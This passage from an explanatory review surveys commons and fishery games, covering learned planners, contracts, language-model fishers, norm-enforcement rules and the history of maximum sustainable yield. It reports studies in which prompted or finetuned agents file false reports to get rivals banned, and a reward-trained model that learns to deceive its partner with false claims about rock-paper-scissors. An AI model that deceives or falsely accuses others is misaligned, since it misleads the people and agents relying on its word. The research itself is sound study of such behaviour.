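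The gains were larger where fish were scarce. Stocks averaged 97 per cent below their unfished level under market prices, 82 per cent below under the equal-weights planner and 63 per cent below under the planner that gave weight only to the stock. The boats wiped out a stock in 9.8 per cent of episodes under market prices, 4.6 per cent under the equal-weights planner and 2.2 per cent under the stock-only planner.

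These results required very large price changes. In the setting with more fish, the equal-weights planner's prices averaged between 170 and 437 per cent above the market's, depending on the kind of fish. Danassis and colleagues then added a penalty for departing from market prices, which reduced the gap to between 17 and 20 per cent. They write that this did not significantly affect the original objectives, and they suggest small price adjustments as a realistic way to use the method. But in their results the stock shortfall rose from 28.7 to 33.6 per cent, close to the market's 34 per cent, so the penalty removed nearly all of the conservation gain.

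They also prove that market prices can lead even a sole owner to fish at full effort until the stock is gone. In their five-year example, full effort reduces the stock to less than a thousandth of its unfished level in five months. But the proof assumes an extraordinary fall in prices. The first month's price must be more than 47 times any later price, the second month's almost 47 times any price after that, and so on. The simulations are better evidence that markets need correcting.

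### Dividing a pool among people

A planner can also decide how much each user gets, in effect setting quotas. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested this on people recruited online in Britain and the United States. Four players depend on a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round the planner hands out units from the pool, and each player keeps some and returns the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, up to the pool's maximum. Players are paid according to their surplus, the units they keep.

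The pool stays the same size if players return $1/1.4$, or about 71 per cent, of what they receive. A player who returns less earns more at first. Unlike fishers, the players cannot take more than the planner gives them.

The planner's objective is the total surplus of all four players over 40 rounds. Koster and colleagues compared it with fixed rules that hand out the whole pool $R$ by mixing equal shares with shares in proportion to what each player last returned, $c_i$:

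$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Suppose the players return 40, 40, 20 and 0 units, which grow to a pool of 140. The equal rule ($w=1$) then gives each player 35 units. The proportional rule ($w=0$) gives them 56, 56, 28 and 0, and the mixed rule ($w=0.5$) gives 45.5, 45.5, 31.5 and 17.5. Under the proportional rule, the fourth player also receives nothing in every later round, because they have no units to return.

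Trying out thousands of bad rules on people would be slow and expensive. Koster and colleagues therefore first recorded 537 games with human players and trained neural networks to imitate them. The planner learned by playing with these imitations, and only then met new people. Forty groups played under each rule:

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | With all four players still taking part | Inequality of surplus (Gini) |
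|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | more than half of those that lasted | just over 0.2 |

The learned planner produced a surplus about 150 per cent greater than the proportional rule did, which was the best of the fixed rules. Inequality was low under the equal rule mostly because the pool soon ran out, leaving everyone poor.

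When the pool was low, the planner favoured players who returned a lot, and it divided the pool more equally as the pool filled up. It cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. The planner's offers predicted what players were about to return, whereas offers under the proportional rule follow what players returned in the previous round. This suggests that the planner was coaxing players into returning resources.

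Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a one-line rule, which uses the formula above but makes the weight on equal shares depend on the pool, $w = (R/200)^{22}$. At 140 units, the weight is practically zero and the rule is proportional. The weight is 0.10 at 180 and 0.32 at 190, and at 200 everybody gets the same. Excluded players come back only when the pool is nearly full and an equal share is large enough to let them take part properly. In a new experiment with people, this rule produced about as much surplus as the learned planner and divided it more equally.

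They then retrained the planner on the enlarged set of human games and compared it with the simple rule in 80 groups each. The new planner earned the players more in total, but the simple rule again produced more equal outcomes. Players also rated the simple rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and said they would rather play under it again.

Part of that preference may come from the instructions. Players under the simple rule read how it worked, while those under the learned planner read only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible. Even so, the planner did better on its own objective, which included neither equality nor the players' opinion of the rule. It traded some equality and player satisfaction for a larger total.

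The planner's advantage grew as players gained experience. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row, each ending at random after at least 25 rounds. Surplus rose from the first game to the third under the planner but fell under the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had read exactly how much they could keep without shrinking the pool.

### Many small pools

Real users often share several resources with different neighbours. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, June 2026) simulated 50 individuals on a network, each with a pool shared with its direct neighbours. A cooperator contributes to its own pool and its neighbours' pools, while a defector contributes nothing. The contributions grow by up to half, and a planner then divides each pool among its members.

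The individuals imitate each other instead of training on a reward. Each compares its latest payoff with that of a random neighbour and is more likely to copy the neighbour's behaviour if the neighbour earned more. Individuals also use up resources over time, and those left with too little cannot cooperate.

The two simple rules failed much as they did with people. Equal division brought cooperation and resources close to zero. Division in proportion to contributions kept about half the population cooperating, but the rest fell into poverty and the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65. A learned planner, rewarded only for average resources per individual, raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent with a Gini of about 0.3 on networks with a few highly connected hubs.

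This planner did not find its policy from the reward alone. Oin and colleagues repeated the training with different amounts of help from "teachers", fixed rules that ran some of the early episodes and that the planner could be trained to imitate:

| Teachers | Imitation | Runs with over 90% cooperation | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 of 8 | 5% |
| Equal and proportional | Yes | 0 of 8 | 61% |
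| Equal, proportional and pool-dependent | No | 0 of 8 | 24% |
| Equal, proportional and pool-dependent | Yes | 7 of 8 | 94% |

The pool-dependent teacher follows the rule that Koster and colleagues distilled from their own planner. The reward was the same throughout, so the outcome ranged from collapse to near-complete cooperation depending on whether the planner began by imitating a good example. The imitation ended halfway through training, but the policy persisted. If the planner makes poor decisions early on, the population becomes one of defectors, and no division of the pools then helps much, so the planner learns little from those decisions.

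The learned planner also sometimes did worse outside its training conditions, which were 200-step episodes on a fixed collection of networks. Over 20,000 steps on new networks, it produced less cooperation and more inequality on two of the four kinds. A simpler rule fitted to its behaviour did not worsen on any of the four. This rule depends on how rich a pool's members are and how many neighbours its owner has. It sometimes leaves more for owners with few neighbours, mostly rewards contributions when the owner has a middling number, and shares more equally around hubs when the pool's members are rich.

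The simpler rule's Gini coefficients were 0.28 on networks with hubs, 0.21 on random networks and 0.05 on networks of mostly local links. These are about the same as if everybody cooperated and each pool were divided equally, so the rule kept the simulated individuals contributing while adding almost no inequality. Oin and colleagues point out that the planner's objective did not guarantee this, since average resources can be high while a few individuals own most of them. Their simulated individuals copy success by a fixed formula, and they tested none of these rules on people.

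### Contracts without a planner

Users might also agree on payments among themselves. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract before the game starts. The contract sets payments between the agents, which depend on what happens in the game and always add up to zero. Any agent can veto it. If all accept, the payments are binding, but each agent still chooses its own actions.

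They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. A contract then requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator 1.5, which leaves both with −1.5. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, because it yields −1 instead of −1.5 if the other cooperates and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other defects. Both players accept the contract, since without it they would both defect and get −2.

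Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this works in every Markov game in which all agents observe the full state, if the choice of contracts is wide enough and only one agent may propose. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one that doesn't rely on threats that nobody would carry out, then gives the agents the largest possible total reward. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent rejects any contract that leaves it worse off than playing without one.
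2. The proposer can therefore get at most the largest possible total minus what the others would get without a contract.
3. A contract that punishes every departure from the best joint plan, and charges the others a suitable fee for signing, gives the proposer exactly that amount.
4. The proposer does best by offering such a contract, and the agents then carry out the best joint plan.

The theorem's contract conserves the fish but gives the whole gain to one boat. Suppose each of the five boats on the lake gets 20 tons if they all overfish and 100 tons if they all show restraint. One boat can propose a contract that fines overfishing and charges each of the other four 80 tons for signing. Those four end up with 20 tons each, the same as if they had all overfished, and the proposer gets 420. The total is the full 500 tons, but equality is only 0.36. The fee is also due before anyone has caught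 a fish, so real boats would have to borrow it.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with PPO agents in several games, including a version of the apple game without a beam. In that game, the contract required an agent to pay the rest of the group up to 10 apples' worth if it ate an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. The agents spent most of their training playing under random contracts, so that they could roughly estimate each contract's value before learning which to propose and accept.

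In groups of four and eight, agents with a contract collected at least as much in total as a single program trained to control all the agents for the common good. That program had to search through every combination of actions, so matching or beating it does not mean reaching the best possible harvest. In groups of two, selfish agents without a contract did best, because the map was large enough to keep them apart.

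The agents negotiated only the size of the payment. The researchers had already decided that it should apply to apples with few others around them, a rule that reflects the most important fact about the resource. They leave learning the form of the contract to future work. The simulation also avoids the problem of enforcement by subtracting the payments directly from an agent's reward.

Letting two or more agents propose contracts might make the result fairer, but the guarantee then fails, because one agent can play to improve its position before another makes an offer. Christoffersen and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants a fair result has to limit how much the agents can transfer, which may lower the total reward.

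## Do the results hold for agents built from language models?

A language model is trained on a vast amount of writing to continue text, then trained further to follow instructions. When one plays the fisher, a program describes the lake in a prompt, the model replies with a number of tons to catch, and the program enters that number in the game. A Q-learning boat updates its table after every month, but in most of these experiments the language model itself doesn't change after a catch, and it receives the result only as text in its next prompt.

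We therefore have to keep three influences apart:

- The stated goal is the text in the prompt that tells the agent what to aim for.
- Earlier training is everything that shaped the model before the game, including what it has read about fishing and any training to be helpful.
- The reward is the number that the game records for each agent, usually its catch.

Bharadwaj and colleagues started their boats with random tables, so any restraint the boats learned came from the reward and exploration. A language model that spares fish may do so because of the wording of its goal or its earlier training, and the reward may have had no effect.

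### Five fishers who can talk

Piatti and colleagues designed the lake for GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), an experiment in which five copies of one model play fishers with names such as John and Kate. Their prompt explains the rules, values a ton of fish at a thousand dollars, and gives each fisher the goal to "optimize his income in the long run over many months". This is an own-catch goal with a long horizon, and the rules don't mention that the game stops after twelve months.

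After each month's fishing, a mayor announces what everyone caught, and the fishers discuss it in a group chat. Each fisher writes down what to remember, and its later prompts include those notes.

The experiment dates from 2024, and its models are now far behind the best available. In its best-known result, no model sustained its resource in more than 54 per cent of runs. That figure combines three scenarios with the same arithmetic: boats fishing a lake, sheep grazing a pasture, and factories polluting a river. In the fishing scenario alone, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo kept the fishery going for all twelve months in all five runs. Eight of the sixteen models in the fishery results emptied the lake in the first month of every run.

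| Model | Months survived on the lake | On the pasture | On the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A Q-learning agent would learn the same policy in all three settings, because its only input is the numbers. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because a fisher has to think about only one quantity, while a shepherd has to think about both sheep and grass. That can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did about as well with sheep as with fish.

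The two models that always survived on the lake caught very different amounts. The GPT-4-turbo fishers landed 109 tons each over the year, close to the sustainable maximum of 120, but the GPT-4o fishers landed only 71.

### "What if everyone did this?"

To find out why so many models failed, Piatti and colleagues gave them short reasoning problems outside the game. When a model had to choose a catch without a group to talk to, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Differences in this score accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. This suggests that many groups collapsed because the models could not work out the consequences of their catches, not because they were selfish, although better models may simply do better at everything.

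The researchers then added a sentence to each fisher's memory warning that the fish population would shrink next month if everyone caught more than a certain number of tons. The program filled in the number. The table shows the effect on the lake.

| Model | Months survived | Catch per fisher (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 20 → 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 → 4.4 | 20 → 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 21 → 42 |
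| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 20 → 79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 20 → 109 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 71 → 117 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 109 → 120 |

(The paper labels the last row's improved results "GPT-4", but the changes it lists match GPT-4-turbo's original scores.) Across all three stories, the sentence added an average of four months of survival and 29 units of catch per agent.

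Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. It is similar to the rule that a Kantian boat follows. But the sentence also states the safe limit, which the models had found hard to calculate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of universalization from the effect of being given the limit. Testing a prompt that gave only the limit would help separate the two. GPT-4o already kept the fish stock from collapsing, and the main benefit in its case was that it stopped fishing too little.

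Conversation also helped reduce overuse. When Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of runs, overuse of the resource rose by 22 per cent. More than half of the messages were negotiation, and most conversations settled on a limit at or below the safe amount, though nothing enforced these agreements.

In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish cooperation before a newcomer arrived. The newcomer was prompted to make money and not to care whether any fish remained, while the others were prompted to care about their village. Across the three stories, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. On the lake, every run still lasted the full year, but equality fell from 0.98 to 0.86. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch, then cut back after the others talked to it. A fleet of Kantian boats cannot respond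 this way to a boat that overfishes. But the newcomer was the same cooperative model prompted to act selfishly, so it may have been easier to persuade than an agent trained to be selfish.

### Other goals and other training

Telling a model to be altruistic does not reliably help. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) gave fishing agents either altruistic or selfish starting prompts. Smaller models depleted the stock early with either prompt. When they had more time to adapt, the selfish groups often lasted longer, because the altruistic ones sometimes caught too little and starved.

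*Social Priors* (2026) instead kept the stated goal the same and changed the agents' earlier training. Every agent was told to maximise its own long-term income, but some used models that extra training had made more prosocial or more antisocial. Replacing one of the five agents with either kind changed how the group's fish stock developed. Agents with the same goal and reward can therefore fish differently because of what they learned before the game.

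### Norms, reports and bans

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, asked whether agents can police each other. Between 4 and 20 of them share a lake with up to 3,000 fish. Each may catch up to 100 fish per round, and its reward is its catch. The remaining fish then grow by

$$0.3\,P\left(1 - \frac{P}{3000}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number left in the water. Growth is highest at 1,500 fish, which produce 225 more per round. If everyone fishes at the maximum, 20 agents destroy the stock in the second harvest, but four do so only in the thirteenth of the 14 harvests. In a small group, overfishing therefore has little time to do damage before the experiment ends.

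The agents must follow norms adapted from the fisheries code of conduct of the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). These include fishing sustainably, being cautious when the effects are uncertain, and reporting catches honestly. Any agent can report another for breaking a norm, and the system may then ban the accused, who earns nothing after that.

None of these agents trains on its catch. Each one sees its reward, but its stated goal is to "Maximize your reward while the fishery survives", which includes keeping the fishery alive as well as catching fish. Half of each group are good agents and half are bad. In some runs, the bad agents are models with extra training on bad medical advice and insecure code, unrelated to fishing. In others, they are ordinary models prompted to win at all costs, sometimes with a hint or a direct instruction to misuse the reports.

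Under the simplest rule, one report is enough for a ban. The bad agents with extra training mostly filed accurate reports in the fishery, although the same kind of agent filed many false ones in two other games, about advertising and chatbots. Ye and Steinhardt explain that removing a greedy fisher leaves more fish for everyone else, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report accurately. The agents prompted to win at all costs accused others indiscriminately, and the system broke down within three rounds because false reports had removed most of the fishers before the fish stock could affect the outcome.

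Ye and Steinhardt then tried four safer rules:

- In Checked, a small language model examines each report before any ban.
- In Backfire, an agent whose report fails this check is itself banned.
- In RepVote, reports from agents with a poor record count for less.
- In EscRepVote, each further false report damages an agent's record more than the last.

RepVote gives an agent with $v$ valid and $f$ false reports a reputation of $(2+v)/(3+v+f)$, which starts at 2/3. After three valid and three false reports, the agent still has a reputation of 0.56, so it can keep making false accusations as long as it mixes in some true ones. EscRepVote replaces $f$ with $k(1+2+\dots+f)$. With $k=3$, the same agent's reputation falls to 0.21, and after ten of each it is 0.07.

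The table compares how well the rules identify norm-breakers in the fishery. Random bans would score 1, and a higher score means a rule bans more norm-breakers for each compliant agent it wrongly bans.

| Rule | Bad agents trained on unrelated data | Prompt to win at all costs | Prompt that hints at misusing reports | Prompt to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report leads to a ban | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
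| Checked | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

No rule works best in every case, but penalizing false reports helped against agents that set out to misuse reporting. In the apple games, an agent loses time and sometimes points when it uses the beam. An agent loses nothing by reporting under the first two rules, so an aggressive agent has no reason to limit its reports.

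We can't tell from these scores whether enforcement saves fish. The main experiments compare enforcement rules with each other, not with a lake that has no enforcement, and they measure who gets banned instead of how much stock remains. It is also uncertain who counts as a norm-breaker. A stronger language model that reviewed 480 fishing agents found violations by 335 of them, or 70 per cent, although only half of each group were supposed to be bad.

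### Draining a shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) replaces fish with electricity. Four copies of a model play electricity users who share a reserve that can hold 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The reserve follows the same kind of growth rule as Ye and Steinhardt's fish and refills fastest when it is half full. Real batteries don't refill this way, so the experiment is better evidence about renewable resources than about power grids.

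Each agent needs 10 kWh at night and has a surplus of 7.25 kWh during the day. It can store that surplus in its own battery or give some to the reserve. At night it can switch off flexible equipment, draw on its battery and request energy from the reserve, and the public grid supplies whatever is still missing. If all four store their whole surplus and switch nothing off, together they need 11 kWh from the reserve every night.

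Each agent is prompted to keep its own electricity service running for as long as the game lasts. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents can't communicate or see what the others have taken, and they don't know that the game ends after 24 rounds.

The researchers changed how fast the reserve refills and kept the agents' needs the same. They measured the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve falls below its fastest-growing level on average:

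$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\max(0,\;S^*_t - S_t)}{S^*_t}$$

Here $S_t$ is the reserve at the end of night $t$ and $S^*_t$ is half its current capacity. A gap of 0 means the reserve never fell below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. The columns give the agents' combined need as a share of the most the reserve can regrow in one round. Each figure averages ten runs.

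| Model | 80% | 100% | 110% | 120% | 120%, with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could cover their needs and overused it when it could not. At 120 per cent, the reserve can regrow 9.17 kWh per round, so to preserve it the four agents together had to give up only about 1.8 kWh, or less than 5 per cent of what each needed at night. Instead, they drained it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs. They then relied on the grid, and between 93 and 99 per cent of their grid use came in the second half of the game. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this overuse self-defeating because the same agents that emptied the reserve later needed it.

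More reasoning before each decision helped Gemini but made no clear difference to the other two. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also casts doubt on reasoning as a general remedy. In its public goods game, players choose how much to contribute to a project that benefits everyone, and models built to reason at length tended to rely on others' contributions.

To judge whether selfishness explained the result, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested users would do. Such users preserve the reserve when their discount factor is 0.95. When it is 0.90, they leave gaps of 0.36 at 110 per cent and 0.58 at 120 per cent, almost exactly the same as Grok's. The researchers therefore describe the models as behaving like impatient optimisers, though they don't claim that the models contain a discount factor.

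The researchers interpret the depletion as a coordination failure, meaning that independent choices led to a bad result that the group could have avoided. The calculations show that a common policy could have sustained the reserve, but they don't establish that coordination was the problem. As the researchers acknowledge, poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern. Giving one agent the whole reserve would be a useful test, because if it still drained the reserve, a coordination failure couldn't be the reason.

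Something other than impatience could also explain the match with selfish users. On the lake, even patient boats can get stuck in an equilibrium where everyone grabs. The search for a selfish solution in the energy game tested only policies that always use the same fractions, and it didn't rule out a second, worse equilibrium at 0.95.

### Training language models on the reward

A closer comparison with the small agents requires language models that are themselves trained on the reward. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning in three two-player games. No resource regrows in these games, so the results show how rewards affect greed towards a partner, but not whether trained models would destroy a fish stock.

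In one game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. A hidden game of rock, paper, scissors decides who values each coin at 10 points and who values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then each claim a number of coins. If both claim all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player. If the player who values the coins more takes them all, the average is 50. The roles change from round to round, so both players gain in the long run if they are honest and let whoever values the coins more take them all.

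The training method is a policy-gradient method that judges each game against the average of other games with the same random events. The researchers used either an agent's own points or both players' points added together as the reward. They also tested Advantage Alignment, which replaces an agent's usual advantage $A^1_t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that also help the partner. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the partner. The agent thus learns to return good or bad treatment, although it still aims for its own reward.

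| First agent's training | Second agent's training | First agent's points per round | Second agent's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared reward | Shared reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Shared reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that Piche and colleagues trained became greedy in all three games when each agent was trained on its own reward. Agents trained on a shared reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other but lost badly to selfish ones. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were better protected against selfish agents. This method was less reliable, since two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents. The same settings also failed in all three runs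 on another model, Olmo 3.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out more cooperative than greedy players, but training on their own reward removed that cooperation, even though players who retaliate can make cooperation stable in this game. The lake experiments left open whether initial restraint would survive such training, because none of the fleets rewarded for their own catch began with restraint.

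Training on the reward also taught one model to deceive. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B, run with little reasoning. The small model learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted the claim. When they trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate instead.

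### What carries over from small agents

Own and shared rewards affect small agents and trained language models similarly, and in both, unconditional cooperators are weak against selfish partners. But the evidence for language models comes from pairs, so it doesn't show whether they would have the credit assignment problem that team-reward boats had in large fleets.

The own-catch result does not hold for prompted models in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues' boats always emptied the lake when rewarded for their own catch, while the best models in GovSim preserved theirs with a goal of maximising their own income. Those models could discuss limits and didn't have to learn by trial and error that fish breed. Caftory and colleagues' small PPO agents, which were rewarded for the apples they collected themselves, could learn only from their own recent experience.

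Both kinds of agent can fish too little, but for different reasons. Team-reward boats held back to offset random catches during training, whereas giving GPT-4o the sentence with the safe limit was enough to make it fish more.

It remains uncertain whether conservation is harder for larger groups of language models. Piatti and colleagues used five agents, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used four. Ye and Steinhardt used up to 20, but combined the results for different group sizes when comparing their enforcement rules.

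## What can a fishery game show about optimisation targets in society?

Researchers who build fishery games often hope to learn something about human institutions as well. Caftory and colleagues, for example, suggest that their method could help in studying how to influence collective behaviour in human societies, and they note that this raises ethical questions about control. A common argument from the games to society goes like this:

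1. People, companies and programs pursue whatever they are scored on.
2. The score usually includes only one party's gains.
3. The costs fall on a stock that many parties share.
4. The better these parties become at raising their scores, therefore, the faster they deplete the stock.

The boats rewarded for their own catch fit this argument because their designers made the first three statements true in the game. Each statement needs separate evidence outside the game.

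### Do people pursue what they are paid for?

A person paid per fish may care about other things too, unlike a boat trained only on its catch. Lavallee, Gifford and colleagues (2024), in *A conservation orientation in commons dilemmas*, tested this with students who fished a simulated ocean. The fish doubled each season up to a limit, as on the lake. Each student believed they were fishing alongside three other people, but the others were computer programs.

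In the first experiment, the ocean held 45 fish worth 10 cents each, and the game lasted up to ten seasons. When the programs fished sustainably, a student could earn up to \$6 by doing the same, and at most \$4.50 by emptying the ocean at once. Only one of 43 students deliberately emptied it, but conserving also paid more.

Another group of students played with programs that overfished. A student who caught less to make up for this could earn only about \$3, so emptying the ocean could pay more. Even so, 44 of 48 students kept the fishery going until the tenth season. Most limited their own catch in several seasons, but not by enough to offset the programs' overfishing, and the stock typically fell to a quarter of its original size.

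The second experiment put money and conservation in conflict. The ocean now held up to 80 fish worth 5 cents each, and the programs always fished sustainably. Some students knew that the tenth season was the last and that another group would inherit the remaining fish. A student who fished sustainably throughout earned about \$5.50. Taking all 80 fish in the last season, instead of the usual 11, would have earned as much as \$3.45 more. An agent that maximised its own catch would take them all, but only four of 61 students deliberately emptied the ocean.

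Even students who had put themselves first in an earlier test often left fish for their successors. In the two versions of the game with a future group, 48 per cent of these students left a full ocean, compared with 64 per cent of those who had preferred equal splits.

These students were playing for a few dollars, and in the second experiment their partners never cheated, so the results may overstate how much people conserve when their income is at stake. Lavallee and colleagues also excluded students who emptied the ocean because they misunderstood the game. That makes sense in a study of motives, but overfishing by mistake still depletes the stock. Counting these students, 21 of 107 (about one in five) emptied the ocean early in the first experiment.

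Field studies also contradict the idea that users of a shared stock inevitably ruin it. Lavallee and colleagues cite numerous case studies, including the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's 1990 work, in which local fishers organised informally to prevent overfishing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists conditions that help a commons last, including monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions, which start small and increase for repeat offenders.

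Sanctions change what a fisher gains by overfishing, so these cases differ from the experiments, where most students conserved even though nobody could punish them. But in the field, the users often made the rules themselves. An agent on the lake can't call a meeting or invent a fine unless the designer has included those actions. The successful cases also don't show how often users try to organise and fail.

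Rewarding an agent for its own catch is a reasonable model of what a fisher is paid for, but a poor default model of what a fisher wants. Researchers can add other motives to the reward, such as a dislike of inequality, but if they choose those motives to fit behaviour they have already seen, the fit is weak evidence that fishers have them. The claim that a system pursues its score is safest for software trained on that score.

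### A target that counts everyone's catch

Fisheries managers have long used maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch that a stock can supply year after year, as a target. Because MSY counts the whole fleet's catch, it resembles a team reward, and its history can help test the idea that overfishing comes from counting only one party's gains.

The standard version uses the same kind of growth formula as Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, where the stock grows most when it is at half its unfished size. A fleet that catches exactly the year's growth keeps the stock steady. The table compares several steady stocks.

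| Stock, as a share of the unfished stock | Yearly catch, as a share of MSY | Fishing pressure, compared with MSY |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 96% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 96% | 0.8 |
| 70% | 84% | 0.6 |

Stocks at 40 and 60 per cent of their unfished size supply the same catch, but the larger one needs a third less fishing pressure. A manager who cares about profit as well as catch would therefore keep a larger stock than one who only maximises the catch. Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused*, recommend rebuilding commercial stocks to about 60 per cent. They would keep small fish such as anchovies above that level, because seabirds and marine mammals eat them.

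Aiming exactly at the maximum is also risky. Suppose the unfished stock is 1,000 tons and MSY is 100 tons a year. If a bad year cuts the stock from 500 to 400 tons, it grows by only 96 tons the next year. A fleet that still takes 100 tons a year shrinks the stock by 4 tons in the first year and by more each year after. Pauly and Froese point out that even a manager who hits the target on average would have too few fish about half the time. They say MSY should be a limit that managers stay below.

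The target also has a political history. Wilbert Chapman, a fish biologist at the US State Department, made MSY the goal of American policy in 1949. His published curve had no numbers on its axes and, Pauly and Froese note, no underlying theory. M. B. Schaefer supplied the growth formula in 1954.

According to an article in The Solutions Journal, Chapman's policy accepted regulation in the North Atlantic, defended unrestricted American tuna fishing off Latin America, and justified keeping Japanese boats out of Alaska's salmon-rich Bristol Bay. In 1955, a conference the State Department organised in Rome adopted maximum sustainable yield (MSY) as the goal of international management. Restrictions could then begin only after scientists had proved overfishing.

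Finley and Oreskes (2013), in *Maximum sustained yield*, argue that the tragedy of the commons is the wrong explanation for much overfishing. In their account, the US State Department used fisheries science to serve its foreign policy. The department feared that countries allowed to restrict fishing in their waters might go on to restrict military vessels.

Environment Hawaii's *Challenging the Dogma of MSY* (2012), a review of Carmel Finley's book on this history, also discusses subsidies. Supporters of MSY expected boats to stop fishing a depleted stock once fishing it became unprofitable, but governments kept funding boats and processing plants. The British scientist Sidney Holt had also warned that pursuing the largest catch would encourage a large, expensive fleet, whose owners would press governments to let them keep fishing.

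The evidence on subsidies shows that Gordon's account of overfishing is incomplete, but doesn't refute it. Suppose a day's catch is proportional to the stock, and boats break even when the stock is at 40 per cent of its unfished size. A subsidy that covers half their costs lowers the break-even point to 20 per cent. Each boat still gains by fishing until the stock falls to that level, so the government's subsidy makes the overfishing worse.

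It is harder to say how far MSY itself was at fault. Pauly and Froese defend the concept and blame its misuse. They note that agencies in several major countries treated stocks as most productive at 30 to 40 per cent of the unfished level, although the original formula puts that level at 50 per cent. Either way, the target was not neutral, even though it counted everyone's catch, because governments decided where it applied and who had to prove harm.

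### One manager, three objectives

The choice of target matters even when there is only one decision-maker. *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) simulates a single manager who decides each year what share of a walleye population anglers may catch. The model is based on lakes in Alberta, where the authorities ration fishing through a lottery. The number of young fish is fairly ordinary in most years, but on average one year in 40 it is 10 to 30 times as high.

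They compared three objectives, each added up over 1,000 years without discounting:

- Total catch is the weight of all the fish caught.
- Stable catch raises each year's catch to the power 0.6 before adding it up. Ten yearly catches of 1 score 10, while a single catch of 10 scores about 4.
- Trophy catch includes only fish more than ten years old.

Some management rules had a fixed form with adjustable settings. In others, a neural network trained with PPO chose the share using noisy surveys of the stock's size and, in some cases, the average weight of the fish. The table shows average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

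| Rule | Total catch | Stable catch | Trophy catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Standard precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule with optimised settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network that sees stock size | 250 | 402 | 93 |
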